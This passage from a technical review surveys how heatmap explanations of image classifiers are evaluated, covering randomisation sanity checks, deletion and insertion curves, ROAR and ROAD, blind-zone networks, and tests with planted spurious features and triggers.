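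So they designed tasks in which the right heatmap would look different. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random network. In another task, they added shapes to MNIST digits, and the method highlighted whichever of the two the network had learned to classify.

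This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends on the network to some extent. It doesn't overturn the finding about the last layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared the trained network with an entirely random one instead of scrambling only those layers. Their result also fits the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which the trained convolutional filters determine which patches of the image remain in the heatmap. Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that a heatmap should depend on the model, but they worry that, once the tasks are fair, the test is so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

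Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. (Several of them had helped to develop LRP, which does badly in such rankings.) They point out that a method can score well by producing noise. When SSIM compares a patch in two heatmaps A and B, one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

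where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. For two unrelated patches of noise the covariance is zero, so the factor is tiny and the heatmaps count as very different. A "method" that ignored the network and printed random speckle would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so they have an advantage here that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

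Scrambling from the top also changes the network less than one might expect. If the intact lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, that surface cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. A faithful heatmap should leave it dark before and after the scrambling. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for a single neuron with random weights, by which a group of inputs has about a 3% chance of outweighing an equally large group of inputs that are ten times stronger. Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores, so a faithful heatmap should not change much.

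These arguments explain why a good heatmap might survive some scrambling. They are less helpful in explaining the cat and spaniel heatmaps, because Sixt and colleagues computed both from an intact network.

Binder and colleagues also found that the scrambling test ranks methods differently from tests that remove highlighted pixels. When they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the scrambling test, guided backpropagation did worse than all three. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the removal test is also imperfect, because blurring creates unnatural images. They would use the scrambling test only as a yes-or-no check on whether the heatmap responds to the weights, not to choose between methods that pass.

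### Repaired versions

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. Their "smooth" version reduces the advantage of noisy methods by averaging the heatmaps for 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added, and comparing the averages before and after scrambling. It also scrambles the layers from the bottom up, so no intact lower layers feed the scrambled ones.

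Their "efficient" version drops the comparison of pictures. It randomises the whole network and calculates how much the complexity of the heatmap rises:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original heatmap, ê is the random network's heatmap, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions, which is high when the values spread evenly over many bins. Hedström and colleagues reason that there is less to explain in a random network, so randomizing the network should raise the entropy of a faithful heatmap.

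Averaging away the noise made gradient methods look worse and barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So noise explains some of the original differences, but apparently not much. The efficient version changed the ranking much more and put guided backpropagation above the plain gradient.

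Hedström and colleagues then measured the reliability of the tests themselves by checking whether scores stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, one of the two new versions was more reliable than the original, though the margins were often within the statistical error. The highest reliability score was 0.74 out of a possible 1.

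The efficient version also has problems. A random heatmap should come last. It usually ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings it still beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. A histogram also doesn't record where the values are. If scrambling moved the highlight from the bird to the water without changing its shape or brightness, the entropy would stay the same and the method would score zero, even though its heatmap had changed.

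The heatmaps from every method tested changed to some degree when the network was randomised. Binder and colleagues recommend treating the test as yes-or-no, and by that standard every method passes, including guided backpropagation.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) try to explain why the methods behave this way in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, which extends the argument of Nie and colleagues to LRP with the positive-only rule and two related methods. All of these methods filter out negative terms during the backward pass, which makes the heatmap look more like the input image. Randomising the weights hardly changes this, as long as the random weights point evenly in all directions. When Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the top layers of VGG-16 to zero, the heatmaps lost much of their content, while randomising those layers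 had little effect.

They present this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues, whose theory implies that no change to the top layers should affect the heatmaps. They also dispute Binder and colleagues' argument that strong activations are responsible, because heatmaps started from the weakest 10% of active units in the higher layers looked the same as those started from the strongest 10%. Even so, their results don't show that these methods explain a class score. Deleting most of a layer is a drastic change, and the heatmaps still barely depend on whether the remaining weights are learned or random.

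Zheng and colleagues' theory helps explain the conflict with removal tests. In their account, a bright pixel feeds many active neurons, so blurring it disturbs the network whichever class it would have predicted. A heatmap can therefore do well on a removal test even if it barely depends on the class. They conclude that these heatmaps show the information the network takes from the image and should not be read as scores of how much each pixel mattered.

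### What a pass proves

Researchers still use the original test and still read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in heatmaps and scrambles it layer by layer. The heatmaps change a lot, and the paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Sarpong and Commey (2026) list failing these checks as a typical fault of methods that alter the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation. That is a safer use of the test, though the variant and the layers matter.

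A method can pass this test even if its heatmaps mark the wrong pixels. If we invert the heatmaps of any method that passes, so that the brightest pixels become the darkest, the inverted heatmaps depend on the network exactly as much as the originals did. Their rank correlation before and after scrambling is also identical, so they pass too. But if the originals marked the pixels the network relied on, the inverted heatmaps mark the pixels it ignored.

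Failing this test is more informative than passing it, provided that the scrambling changed what the network computes and that the comparison didn't ignore the signs of the heatmap's values or favor noisy heatmaps. If a heatmap stays the same while the class scores become meaningless, it cannot be explaining those scores. Grad-CAM, the method that most incremental-learning researchers use when they preserve heatmaps, passes this test, but it can still highlight a part of the image that a specially masked network cannot use.

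## Does removing the highlighted pixels change the prediction?

Researchers can check whether a heatmap marks the pixels a network relies on by removing the bright ones and running the network again. If the flicker classifier relies on the bird's head and the heatmap highlights it, removing those pixels should quickly lower the "flicker" score.

Selvaraju and colleagues ran an early version of this test when they compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on photographs from PASCAL, a standard image collection. The two methods' scores had a weak rank correlation of 0.254. If the scores follow a joint bell curve, the methods would agree on which of two random patches matters more about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Guided backpropagation had a correlation of 0.168 with occlusion, which corresponds to about 56% agreement under the same assumption. Guided Grad-CAM had a slightly higher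 correlation than either, at 0.261, even though it fails the scrambling test. Some of the disagreement may arise because occlusion covers one patch at a time and so misses redundant evidence.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* introduced two scores that researchers still use widely. Deletion removes pixels in order from brightest to darkest in the heatmap and records the class probability after each step. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve, so a good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

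Here are deletion curves for two imaginary heatmaps of the flicker:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Heatmap B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

The area for A is 0.2 × (0.90/2 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.00/2) = 0.24. A scores better because removing the brightest fifth of its pixels cut the network's confidence by more than half.

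With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, the RISE method scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. These tests somewhat favor RISE, because it also builds its heatmaps by masking images and measuring the output.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) notes that both scores depend only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels. Squaring every value in a heatmap of positive numbers would make the picture look much more concentrated without changing either score.

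The scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. If we restore an oval region onto a plain canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon. *RISE* therefore starts insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp outlines. For deletion it uses a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper heatmaps do better on deletion and more spread-out ones do better on insertion. Insertion starts from a nearly empty image, so a heatmap scores better if it brings in some secondary context early. The paper treats deletion as the better test because the first deletion steps stay close to the real photograph.

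### Redundant evidence

Suppose y = max(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = x₂ = 1, and removing an input means setting it to 0. Removing either input alone leaves y at 1 because the other is enough on its own, like the flicker's head or breast. Occlusion therefore gives both inputs a score of zero, even though y depends on both.

Deletion and insertion remove or restore inputs cumulatively, which helps, but only partly. Add a third input, x₃, that has no effect on y, and compare three heatmaps that rank the inputs differently:

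| Order, brightest first | y during deletion | Deletion area | y during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

The heatmap in the middle row ranks one of the two relevant inputs first, the useless input second, and the other relevant input third. Deletion gives it the same score as a heatmap that ranks the useless input first, while insertion gives it the same score as the correct heatmap. Photographs contain a lot of this kind of redundancy because neighbouring pixels are so alike.

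### Retraining on damaged images

The main fault of these tests is that removing pixels produces an image unlike any in the training data. The network's confidence may fall because the removed pixels mattered, or because the altered image differs so much from the training images.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the damaged images, but the original network couldn't use it.

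Their solution is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the brightest 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better heatmap. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues removed pixels chosen at random or by an edge filter, neither of which uses the network. They first tested the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. Even the worst possible ranking appeared to work without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones remained.

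On ImageNet photographs, removing the pixels highlighted by the most popular methods reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 66.75% for the gradient, 68.20% for integrated gradients and 70.38% for guided backpropagation, compared with 63.53% for random removal. Two variants did far better. Averaging the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image lowered accuracy to 11.09%, and taking the variance of those gradients, a method called VarGrad, lowered it to 10.41%. These two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

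One limitation of ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one that produced the heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, it is hard to know why. For example, if a Waterbirds classifier relies on the background, a faithful heatmap highlights the water, so ROAR removes the water from every image. The new network can then learn to recognise the birds instead, which keeps accuracy high and gives the faithful heatmap a bad score.

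Retraining also makes redundancy harder to handle. In the max example, a new model trained without x₁ would learn to use x₂. Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop when the last redundant input is removed. They accept that ROAR can fail for very simple models that ignore some of their inputs, but consider it valid for deep networks, which can use all of them.

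### Holes that give away the answer

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with ROAR. If the label depends on whether an object is on the left or the right, for example, a good heatmap highlights the object, and removing the highlighted pixels leaves a grey hole on that side. The retrained network can infer the label from the hole's position, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap scores badly.

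They describe the leak with an identity from information theory:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask (the set of removed pixels), x′ is the image after filling, and I measures how much information one variable gives about another. The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the remaining pixels add to the mask, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second term is the information about the class in the mask's shape. The third term can cancel the second, but it vanishes if the mask is easy to recover from the filled image, as when every missing pixel has the same colour.

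The masks themselves can reveal much about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks without pixel values for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one method, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

To fill the holes less conspicuously, they set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are also missing, this gives a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little random noise to make the filled areas harder to detect.

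To check whether the new fill helped, they ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a constant fill and retraining, the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). With the new fill, their correlation was 0.61. Retraining also became largely unnecessary, because rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal. The version without retraining, called ROAD (RemOve And Debias), took 33 seconds per method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR, and it tests the original network instead of a new one.

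The new fill also changed how the methods ranked. Among four versions of integrated gradients, ordinary smoothing ranked first and the squared and variance versions ranked last. Hooker and colleagues had found the opposite on ImageNet. The datasets differ, but constant filling with retraining had also ranked ordinary smoothing last on CIFAR-10 when the most important pixels were removed first.

### Blurry heatmaps score better

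Blurring a heatmap can improve its score, even though blurring uses neither the network nor the photograph and so cannot add information about either. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps from several methods and ran the tests again. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

They also give a small example of how this can happen. An image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is the value of the first. If a heatmap marks the first pixel for some networks and the second for others, removing the marked pixel removes the information about the label only some of the time. If every heatmap is replaced with one that always marks the first pixel, removal always takes away that information, so the score is perfect, but the heatmap no longer depends on the network.

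With real photographs, the shape of the removed area seems to matter a great deal. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues removed 90% of each image at random, without using a heatmap. Retrained networks still reached 61.95% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 5.33% when they formed a single rectangle.

The rectangles show that a method can do very well on ROAR just by removing pixels in clumps. This doesn't prove that blurred heatmaps are less faithful, because blurring might average out noise and bring the ranking closer to the truth, even though it adds no information.

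Grad-CAM heatmaps are blurry because each cell covers a large square of the photograph. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that Grad-CAM did slightly better under ROAR than the paper's own, more detailed method, but that the detailed method did about as well after smoothing. Some of Grad-CAM's success on these tests may therefore come from its low resolution.

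### A case study in breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, published in September 2026, shows how much these choices matter in a medical setting. The researchers trained a transformer to classify MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant. They had 1,022 scans and kept 116 for testing. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, but the researchers argue that an explanation should be faithful to a mediocre model too.

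They compared seven methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only attention weights. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout, which weights the attention matrices by gradients before combining them across layers, also use gradients. They removed patches in steps of 5%, using four removal methods. Three replaced each patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from drawing any information from the patch, so no replacement is needed.

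These are the deletion scores for some of the methods, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout ranked first with black patches, Grad-CAM ranked first with white patches or the darkest value, and they tied under attention masking. The differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the order really changed. Black patches had a much clearer effect. With them, every method did about as well as random removal, probably because the patches were far darker than anything in the scans and disrupted the classifier wherever they were placed. With attention masking,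 the best methods did much better than random.

The ranking of the top two methods, gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM, also depended on how much of the deletion curve the researchers counted. The two tied over the whole curve, but gradient attention rollout led over the first 30%, with a lower score of 0.110 against 0.117. Grad-CAM led on insertion, with 0.637 against 0.621, though the intervals again overlap.

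The choice of class caused a larger reversal. Grad-CAM explains the score of one class, whereas attention rollout gives the same heatmap for every class. To compare them fairly, the researchers made versions of the gradient methods that average over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, moving it from joint first to last among the methods that don't target a specific class. Much of its advantage therefore came from targeting a specific class.

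The study recommends attention masking for transformers, and separate comparisons for methods that explain a particular class and methods that don't. It also recommends testing heatmaps quantitatively before clinicians interpret them, rather than judging them by whether they look medically plausible. Most of the class-specific heatmaps highlighted the lesion in malignant scans, yet their scores differed widely. The study covers only one task and one network, so its ranking may not hold elsewhere. Attention masking may also distort the scores somewhat, since a network trained only on complete scans could behave oddly when patches are missing.

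### Do the best methods still trade places?

Results from 2026 suggest that they do. Schinagl and colleagues trained a separate network, called AHA, to produce heatmaps that score well on deletion and insertion. They compared it with two other recent methods for transformers. TIS removes groups of patches and measures the effect, and MDA searches for the best order of patches separately for each image. All the scores below are for the same image classifier, and higher is better:

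| Test | TIS | MDA | AHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, 50,000 images | 0.638 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Insertion, MDA's own procedure | 0.761 | 0.856 | 0.862 |
| MAS | 0.230 | 0.497 | 0.471 |
| ROAD | 0.543 | 0.498 | 0.555 |

MDA's procedure uses 5,000 images that the classifier labels with high confidence, and adapts the blur to each image. These choices moved TIS from first to last on insertion. MDA ranks first on the MAS metric, which accounts for the size of the attributions as well as their order. On the ROAD metric, AHA ranks first and MDA ranks last.

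Some results are more stable. If AHA makes three further adjustments for each image, it has the best deletion score on all three classifiers in the study, whether the fill is black, grey or blurred. But AHA is trained to optimise this score. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), discussing a different metric, points out that comparing methods on a metric is biased if one of them optimises it. AHA's good result on ROAD is more independent evidence, although ROAD also works by removing pixels.

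Grad-CAM's ranking varies the most. On the transformer in the table above, it had the worst deletion and insertion scores of all the methods Schinagl and colleagues tested, although it tied for the best deletion score on the breast MRI transformer. On a modern convolutional network, it did better than AHA on insertion with black and grey fills, even after AHA's adjustments, and slightly worse with a blurred fill. It did much worse than AHA on deletion.

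Removal scores also depend on how the network was trained. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) applied Grad-CAM to networks trained by ordinary classification and to networks trained to pull images of the same class together in an internal space and push different classes apart. Grad-CAM generally scored as more faithful on the second kind. Either its heatmaps were better there, or those networks reacted differently to damaged images. In both cases, a good removal score for Grad-CAM on one network is weak evidence about another, and in incremental learning the network changes with every new task.

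## Do heatmaps find what a network is known to use?

In removal tests, researchers infer what a network uses from how its output changes when the image is damaged. They can also test heatmaps on a network whose dependence on the input they already know, because they built it to ignore part of the image or planted a clue in its training data. They can then compare the heatmap with what the network is known to use. Grad-CAM can fail this comparison even on a network small enough to check by hand.

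### One weight for a whole feature map

Suppose the last convolutional layer produces a single feature map with two positions, A = (3, 1), and the class score is

y = 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2

The gradients are 0 and 2, so only the second position contributes to the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 1 and multiplies the whole map by it, which gives (3, 1). The heatmap is therefore brightest at the first position, which contributes nothing. If the weights in the score were −1 and 3, the average and the heatmap would be the same, even though the first position would lower the score by 3.

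Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

HiResCAM = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

In the example this gives (0 × 3, 2 × 1) = (0, 2), which adds up to the class score.

HiResCAM provably highlights exactly the locations that raise the class score if the network has only one fully connected layer after its convolutional layers and the heatmap comes from the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant, so the gradient for each activation is its weight. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient, which gives the terms of the sum. The guarantee doesn't extend to earlier layers or to networks that end in several fully connected layers,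 such as VGG-16. It also covers only the cells of the last convolutional layer's grid, not the image pixels beneath them.

Grad-CAM does not have this fault on networks that average each final feature map before the last layer, such as ResNets and DenseNets, where it gives the same heatmaps as HiResCAM. To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without this averaging step. On those networks, Grad-CAM's heatmaps differed from the exact division of the score for all 20 object classes. HiResCAM's heatmaps indicated that a separate network for chest scans had used the lungs to predict lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM's highlighted the heart and the body wall.

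### A network with a blind zone

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows that Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that a network ignores. The paper begins with a theorem about a small untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. The weights attached to the lower half of the feature maps are zero, so the network ignores that half, and all the other weights are random. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is above zero wherever the image isn't completely black, including in the half that the network ignores.

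The ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM partly explains this. With random weights, the total at an active position is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU keeps only the positive totals, so the average is above zero. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, which might behave differently.

So they trained such a network, a VGG-16 modified so that its last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the rest of the network. The upper five rows still draw on some of the image below them, so only the lowest 54 of 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output at all. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs well. The correct label was among its five highest-scoring classes 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

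Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 test images, each showing one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind zone. For STACK-MIX they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another. They scored each heatmap by taking the square root of the summed squared brightness in the blind zone and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole heatmap:

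| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A correct heatmap would score zero, and a uniformly bright one would score 49%. Grad-CAM does much better than the uniform heatmap, but it still clearly highlights an animal in the blind zone, which the network cannot use. Eigen-CAM does slightly worse than the uniform heatmap. Enlarging a coarse grid can't be the cause of these errors, because the nearest cells that the network uses are well above the blind zone.

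The CAM methods share a fault, which is that they give each feature map a single weight. A map that responds to the upper animal's fur gets a high weight because it raises the class score, but it also responds to the lower animal's fur. Gradients aren't the cause, since Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM have the same fault and don't use them.

HiResCAM avoids this because the gradient is zero for any cell the network doesn't use. But it leaves the lower 61% of the picture dark, although only 24% is unseen, so a viewer would wrongly conclude that the middle of the picture had no effect.

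### Planting a cause

A blind zone can only reveal false highlights. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups put a known cause into the training data to test whether heatmaps also highlight what a network uses.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object classifier's accuracy to 9.7%, and replacing the scenes with grey reduced the scene classifier's accuracy to 9.8%. Each classifier had ten classes, so guessing would give about 10%. A good heatmap method should therefore make the same dog much brighter for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the methods they tried.

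They also varied how much a dog mattered to a scene classifier. When only the bamboo forests in the training data contained dogs, removing the dogs from test images cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten scenes contained dogs, removing them cut it only from 95% to 93%. Across a series of such networks, Grad-CAM's brightness on the dog fell roughly as the dog's effect on accuracy fell. Guided backpropagation outlined the dog almost regardless of that effect.

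In a third test, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog's pixels until adding the dog to a scene hardly changed any of the network's outputs. Most methods still made that region much brighter in their heatmaps for over 80% of the images, but Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did not. These are good results for Grad-CAM, but they come from ResNets, where averaging the gradients does no harm.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images that showed every bird against sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had learned the backgrounds. They compared heatmaps from 15 methods, not including Grad-CAM, with a mask that marked only the background. For most methods, the structural similarity between heatmap and mask was between 0.44 and 0.70.

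A second, more lenient mask gave scores between 0.78 and 0.98. This mask is the first one multiplied by the method's own heatmap for the background alone, so the scores partly compare a method with itself. The effect can be large, as with VarGrad, which scored 0.98 on the lenient mask and 0.075 on the original.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They found that a network trained on the birds and dogs could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone. The network could therefore have used the animals as well as the planted cause, so a heatmap that marked some of the bird might have been correct. They objected similarly to Yang and Kim's dogs, since a scene classifier can always rely on the scene. Yang and Kim's removal experiments partly answer this, because they measured how much accuracy depended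 on the dogs.

Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species, reassigned the labels at random, and altered only the images with one of the new labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. Nothing else in the photographs predicted the new labels, so a network with over 95% accuracy had to be using the altered region. They trained 100 ResNet-34s, and 70% passed that threshold.

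Almost all of the attribution should then fall inside the region. SHAP did best of five methods, which included Grad-CAM, with an average of 69% of its attribution inside the region. But the region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random heatmap would have had about 40% of its attribution there. No method was consistently close to 100%.

The measure is harsh because it adds up absolute values over every pixel. A heatmap with a bright spot on the watermark and faint speckle everywhere else can score badly, even though a person would read it correctly. The results during training are harder to explain this way. As a network's accuracy rose, it must have been relying more on the altered region, but only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent rise in attribution to that region.

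Zhou and colleagues also noticed a difficulty when the clue is something missing from the image. If only one class has watermarks, the network can recognise the other class by the lack of one. The correct heatmap for an image without a watermark would highlight the empty corner where the watermark would have been. Most of the methods found a watermark more easily than its absence. Even if a heatmap did highlight the right corner, a viewer who saw only plain sky there would probably not guess why.

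### Clues nobody is looking for

The researchers in all of these tests knew what to look for, but someone inspecting a medical classifier usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs with a spurious feature (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) added to one class. They counted a network as relying on the feature if adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the class trained with it, and as normal if it switched at most 10%.

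They then compared heatmaps of tagged images with a mask marking only the tag. These are the similarities for the dog photographs:

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps matched the tag nearly as well when the network ignored it (second column) as when the network used it (first column), and the gradient heatmaps matched it better when the network ignored it. The gap was wider on hand X-rays (0.67 against 0.46 for integrated gradients), so the heatmaps carried some information there. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

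The task is even harder if the inspector has no tagged images. A network that relies on the tag may classify untagged images by sensible features, and a faithful heatmap will show those features. On untagged hand X-rays, the heatmaps of tag-reliant and normal networks differed, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation. But an inspector with only one network has no normal version to compare it with, and the difference doesn't show that a tag is the cause.

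Adebayo and colleagues also tested this on people in the 2020 study. The 54 participants rated how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradient and SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median rating fell from 4 for a normal network to 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both networks. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the faulty network. Across all the faults in the study, participants relied mainly on the predicted labels.

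In the 2022 study of 200 participants, people who had no warning about spurious features gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 when they saw SmoothGrad heatmaps and 4 when they saw no explanation. The medians were the same among people who had been warned. The heatmaps seem to have made people a little more cautious, but that doesn't show that they found the fault. The median dropped to 2 only among people who had both a warning and a different kind of explanation, one that tests whether a concept chosen in advance affects the output.

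*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a less negative conclusion. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation on this task and argues that some may be effective even when the spurious feature is unknown.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested heatmaps on what should have been an easier task. They planted triggers, small pictures that make a network give a wrong answer chosen in advance. A smiley face, for instance, made a ResNet-50 label photographs "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Each trigger was 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, and the researchers gave every method images that already contained the trigger.

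They tested 16 attribution methods on the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and measured the correlation between each heatmap and the trigger's square. They also scored an edge detector, which only occlusion consistently beat. The plain gradient, LIME and a few others did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the rest mostly fell short of it. The 16 methods included Guided Grad-CAM but not plain Grad-CAM.

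The design suits occlusion, because covering one patch at a time can find a single compact cause, and measuring correlation with a filled square gives solid blocks higher scores than outlines. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with small features, large ones and combinations. Two of their four triggers were combinations. For example, a green star made the network answer "orangutan" only if the photograph showed a wallet, so a complete explanation would have to mark the wallet too. Still, most methods did not clearly find a square that changes the answer over 90% of the time, which is about as strong a cause as one could plant.

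### Birds made of parts

Planted tags and triggers are cruder than the features that distinguish one bird from another. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50 imaginary species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They could remove the beak and render the bird again without leaving a grey hole. They also trained the network on birds with missing parts, which avoids the main fault of deletion tests, that the altered images are unlike anything the network saw in training.

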